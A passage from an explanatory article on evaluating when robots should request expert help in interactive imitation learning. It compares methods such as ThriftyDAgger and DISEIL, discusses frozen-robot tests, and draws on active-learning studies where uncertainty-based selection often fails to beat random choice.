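Help changes both the states these robots reach and the robots themselves, a problem that would remain even if human effort were matched perfectly. The earlier tests did not have this problem. In the CoinRun study, help changed only the states the agent reached.

Suppose gates A and B each collect 1,000 expert steps on the ring task. Most of A's queries are about picking up the ring, and most of B's are about placing it. After training, A's robot picks up the ring in 90% of attempts and places it in half of those. B's robot picks it up in half of its attempts and places it in 90% of those. Both succeed 45% of the time. In the next round, A's robot reaches the placement in 90% of attempts, so A has many chances to query it. B now has to detect the failed pickups. The gates are now monitoring robots with different weaknesses, which depend on each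 gate's earlier queries.

The scores also change as the robot learns. ThriftyDAgger's novelty score depends on networks trained on the data it has collected, so the same state may look novel in one run and familiar in another. Its risk score depends on the robot's current policy. The final success rate therefore measures the whole learning loop, including how long the expert stays in control and how the robot learns from the examples.

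Recent methods differ in how they handle a robot that changes as it learns. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that uncertainty scores with preset thresholds adapt poorly as the robot improves. In a driving example, such a score missed a safety violation and later triggered a request for help when the car was behaving correctly. The paper instead trains a gate to imitate a person's decisions about when to intervene. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compares the robot's planned actions with those supported by its data, trains on the recorded interventions and then redeploys the robot to collect more. Li and colleagues use a separate model, rather than the robot's internals, to estimate progress from camera images on a scale from 0 to 1. Their gate requests help if progress has fallen sharply over a short period or shows no upward trend over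 a longer one.

### Scoring every gate on one frozen robot

Running every gate over one log, as in the CoinRun section, also keeps the robot's learning from affecting the comparison. Li and colleagues did this on four simulated tasks, with 200 recorded attempts per task. They set aside 50 for training the gates that need it and tested all gates on the other 150. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed attempts on which the gate fires and the share of successful attempts on which it doesn't. Their gate had the highest peak balanced accuracy on every task, at least 0.96. A simple timer might also score well, as the step number did on the household tasks, so they also needed to measure how early each gate fires. On accuracy and speed combined, their gate was far ahead on two tasks and at least level with the rest on the other two.

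Two details limit the comparison with ThriftyDAgger. Its scores came from networks that had completed its three rounds of training, but the recorded attempts came from the starting robot. Its risk score may therefore have been low in states that its improved robot could handle but the starting robot could not. Li and colleagues also used attempts labelled as successes or failures to choose their gate's settings from 3,600 combinations, while each competing method had only one adjustable threshold. They tested the chosen settings on separate attempts, but the competing methods had less room to benefit from the labels.

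They then ran the full learning loop, with three rounds of 3,000 expert actions for every method and three training runs each. Once the expert took over, it finished the attempt. Their gate led to the highest final success on two of the four tasks and was competitive on the others, so better detection on the frozen robot did not always produce the best robot. They matched the methods only on successful expert actions, so the number of interventions and the effort spent on failed ones could still differ.

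Li and colleagues ran two rounds on four tasks with a real robot arm. Success rates on the four tasks started at 65%, 20%, 35% and 75%. They went to 80%, 40%, 45% and 90% with the team's gate, and to 55%, 25%, 50% and 80% with ThriftyDAgger. Each rate comes from 20 attempts, so one attempt changes it by 5 percentage points.

A frozen test removes the effect of training, but the result may not hold for later robots. An early robot might fail mostly by dropping things and a later one by getting stuck. Repeating the test on robots saved after each round would show whether the ranking changes. Repeating the whole loop with different random seeds is also important, because an early query can affect all later ones. The ring task had only one training run per method.

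### Exchanging the collected data

Another partial remedy is to evaluate the collected data by training other learners on it. This idea comes from *active learning*, in which a model chooses examples from a pool and a person labels them. Active learning is a simpler setting than robotics because only the training data can differ between methods. Every method gets the same number of labels, each label takes similar effort, and the pool does not react to the choices.

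Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested three text classifiers on four data sets. The SVM is a linear model, and the CNN and LSTM are neural networks. Each classifier repeatedly chose the texts it was most uncertain about. The researchers then trained every classifier on every set collected this way and on random sets of the same size, and averaged the results over ten runs. These are the accuracies, in percent, for telling subjective from objective sentences with a fifth of the pool labelled.

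| Model trained | Random data | SVM's choices | CNN's choices | LSTM's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| CNN | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| LSTM | 86.7 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.6 |

The LSTM scored 0.9 points higher with data it had selected than with random data, and 0.9 points lower with data the CNN had selected. Across all four data sets at this size, models did better than with random data in 10 of 12 cases when trained on their own selections, but in only 10 of 24 when trained on another model's. With half as many labels, the counts were 7 of 12 and 10 of 24. Part of the benefit therefore depended on training the same model that had selected the data. On a different task, finding names in text, data selected by another model was always at least as good as random data. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) also finds that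 transfer is generally reasonable between pretrained transformer language models, which resemble each other more than an SVM resembles an LSTM.

Hoque and colleagues could have used a similar test to separate the amount of data from its quality. They could have drawn whole interventions from ThriftyDAgger's 4,153 expert steps until they added up to LazyDAgger's 996, then trained new robots on each set with identical settings. If ThriftyDAgger's data still produced the better robot, the length of its interventions could not fully explain the difference. But the test would not isolate the gate's effect, because the data also reflect which states each robot reached.

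### Against random selection

Lowell and colleagues found that no single method of choosing examples was reliably better than random choice. Some method usually beat random choice on a given data set, but which method did so varied. A developer able to compare them all would not need active learning. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) attributes the field's inconsistent results to a lack of systematic and realistic tests.

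In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Each method chose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, and they repeated training with five seeds. They found no significant gain over choosing comparisons at random. One method chose the comparisons on which the model was least certain. Gleave and Irving suspect that it failed because people often disagree on such comparisons, so the labels are close to random and the model learns little from them.

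Two other methods used several models trained on different resamples, much as ThriftyDAgger does. These methods didn't beat random choice either, although disagreement among the models should show where more data would help. Gleave and Irving tested the scores against known label probabilities and found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between disagreement and error. They suspect the models were too alike because all started from the same pretrained model. ThriftyDAgger's small networks may differ more, so this result does not show that its novelty score fails too.

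*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) compares its own method with a random control and with Diff-DAgger, a gate that uses the robot's training loss as its uncertainty score. The study gave every method 20 demonstrations and the same starting data, expert and schedule, and retrained the robot from scratch after each demonstration. The *DISEIL* method groups the robot's failures by the positions of the objects, picks a common and serious group, and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. The random control picks any recorded failure. The table gives the final success rates in percent, averaged over nine runs for the grid maze and five for the other tasks.

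| Method | Grid maze | Pushing a block | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | 89.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 88.7 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Diff-DAgger | – | 94.1 | 84.2 |
| Failure with the highest loss | 89.1 | 92.0 | 81.8 |
| DISEIL | 91.3 | 96.1 | 88.6 |

ThriftyDAgger scored close to the random control on the first two tasks and 2.8 points above it on the third. Its standard errors were 0.6, 3.2 and 1.2 points, so only the third result suggests an advantage. This control is stronger than querying at random moments because it uses information about which attempts failed. Diff-DAgger beat the control by almost 12 points on the pushing task, so an uncertainty score can work much better than random querying when queries supply training data.

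The highest-loss row shows another way that finding errors differs from choosing training data. Choosing the worst failure each time produced demonstrations on which the robot's loss was about as high as with DISEIL, but final success was 4.4 points lower on average. Khanal and colleagues suggest that this rule keeps correcting similar failures and neglects others. If a robot fails in three ways, twenty demonstrations of the worst one may each look informative and still leave the other two uncorrected. An estimator that scores one state at a time cannot detect this, because the value of a demonstration depends on which others the robot already has.

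Khanal and colleagues consider this comparison preliminary because it covers only three settings. DISEIL also reads exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate. Its demonstrations may take the expert longer because they may start earlier in an attempt than those of the other methods. Khanal and colleagues did not measure that extra time, and they propose repeating the comparison with a budget of expert-controlled steps.
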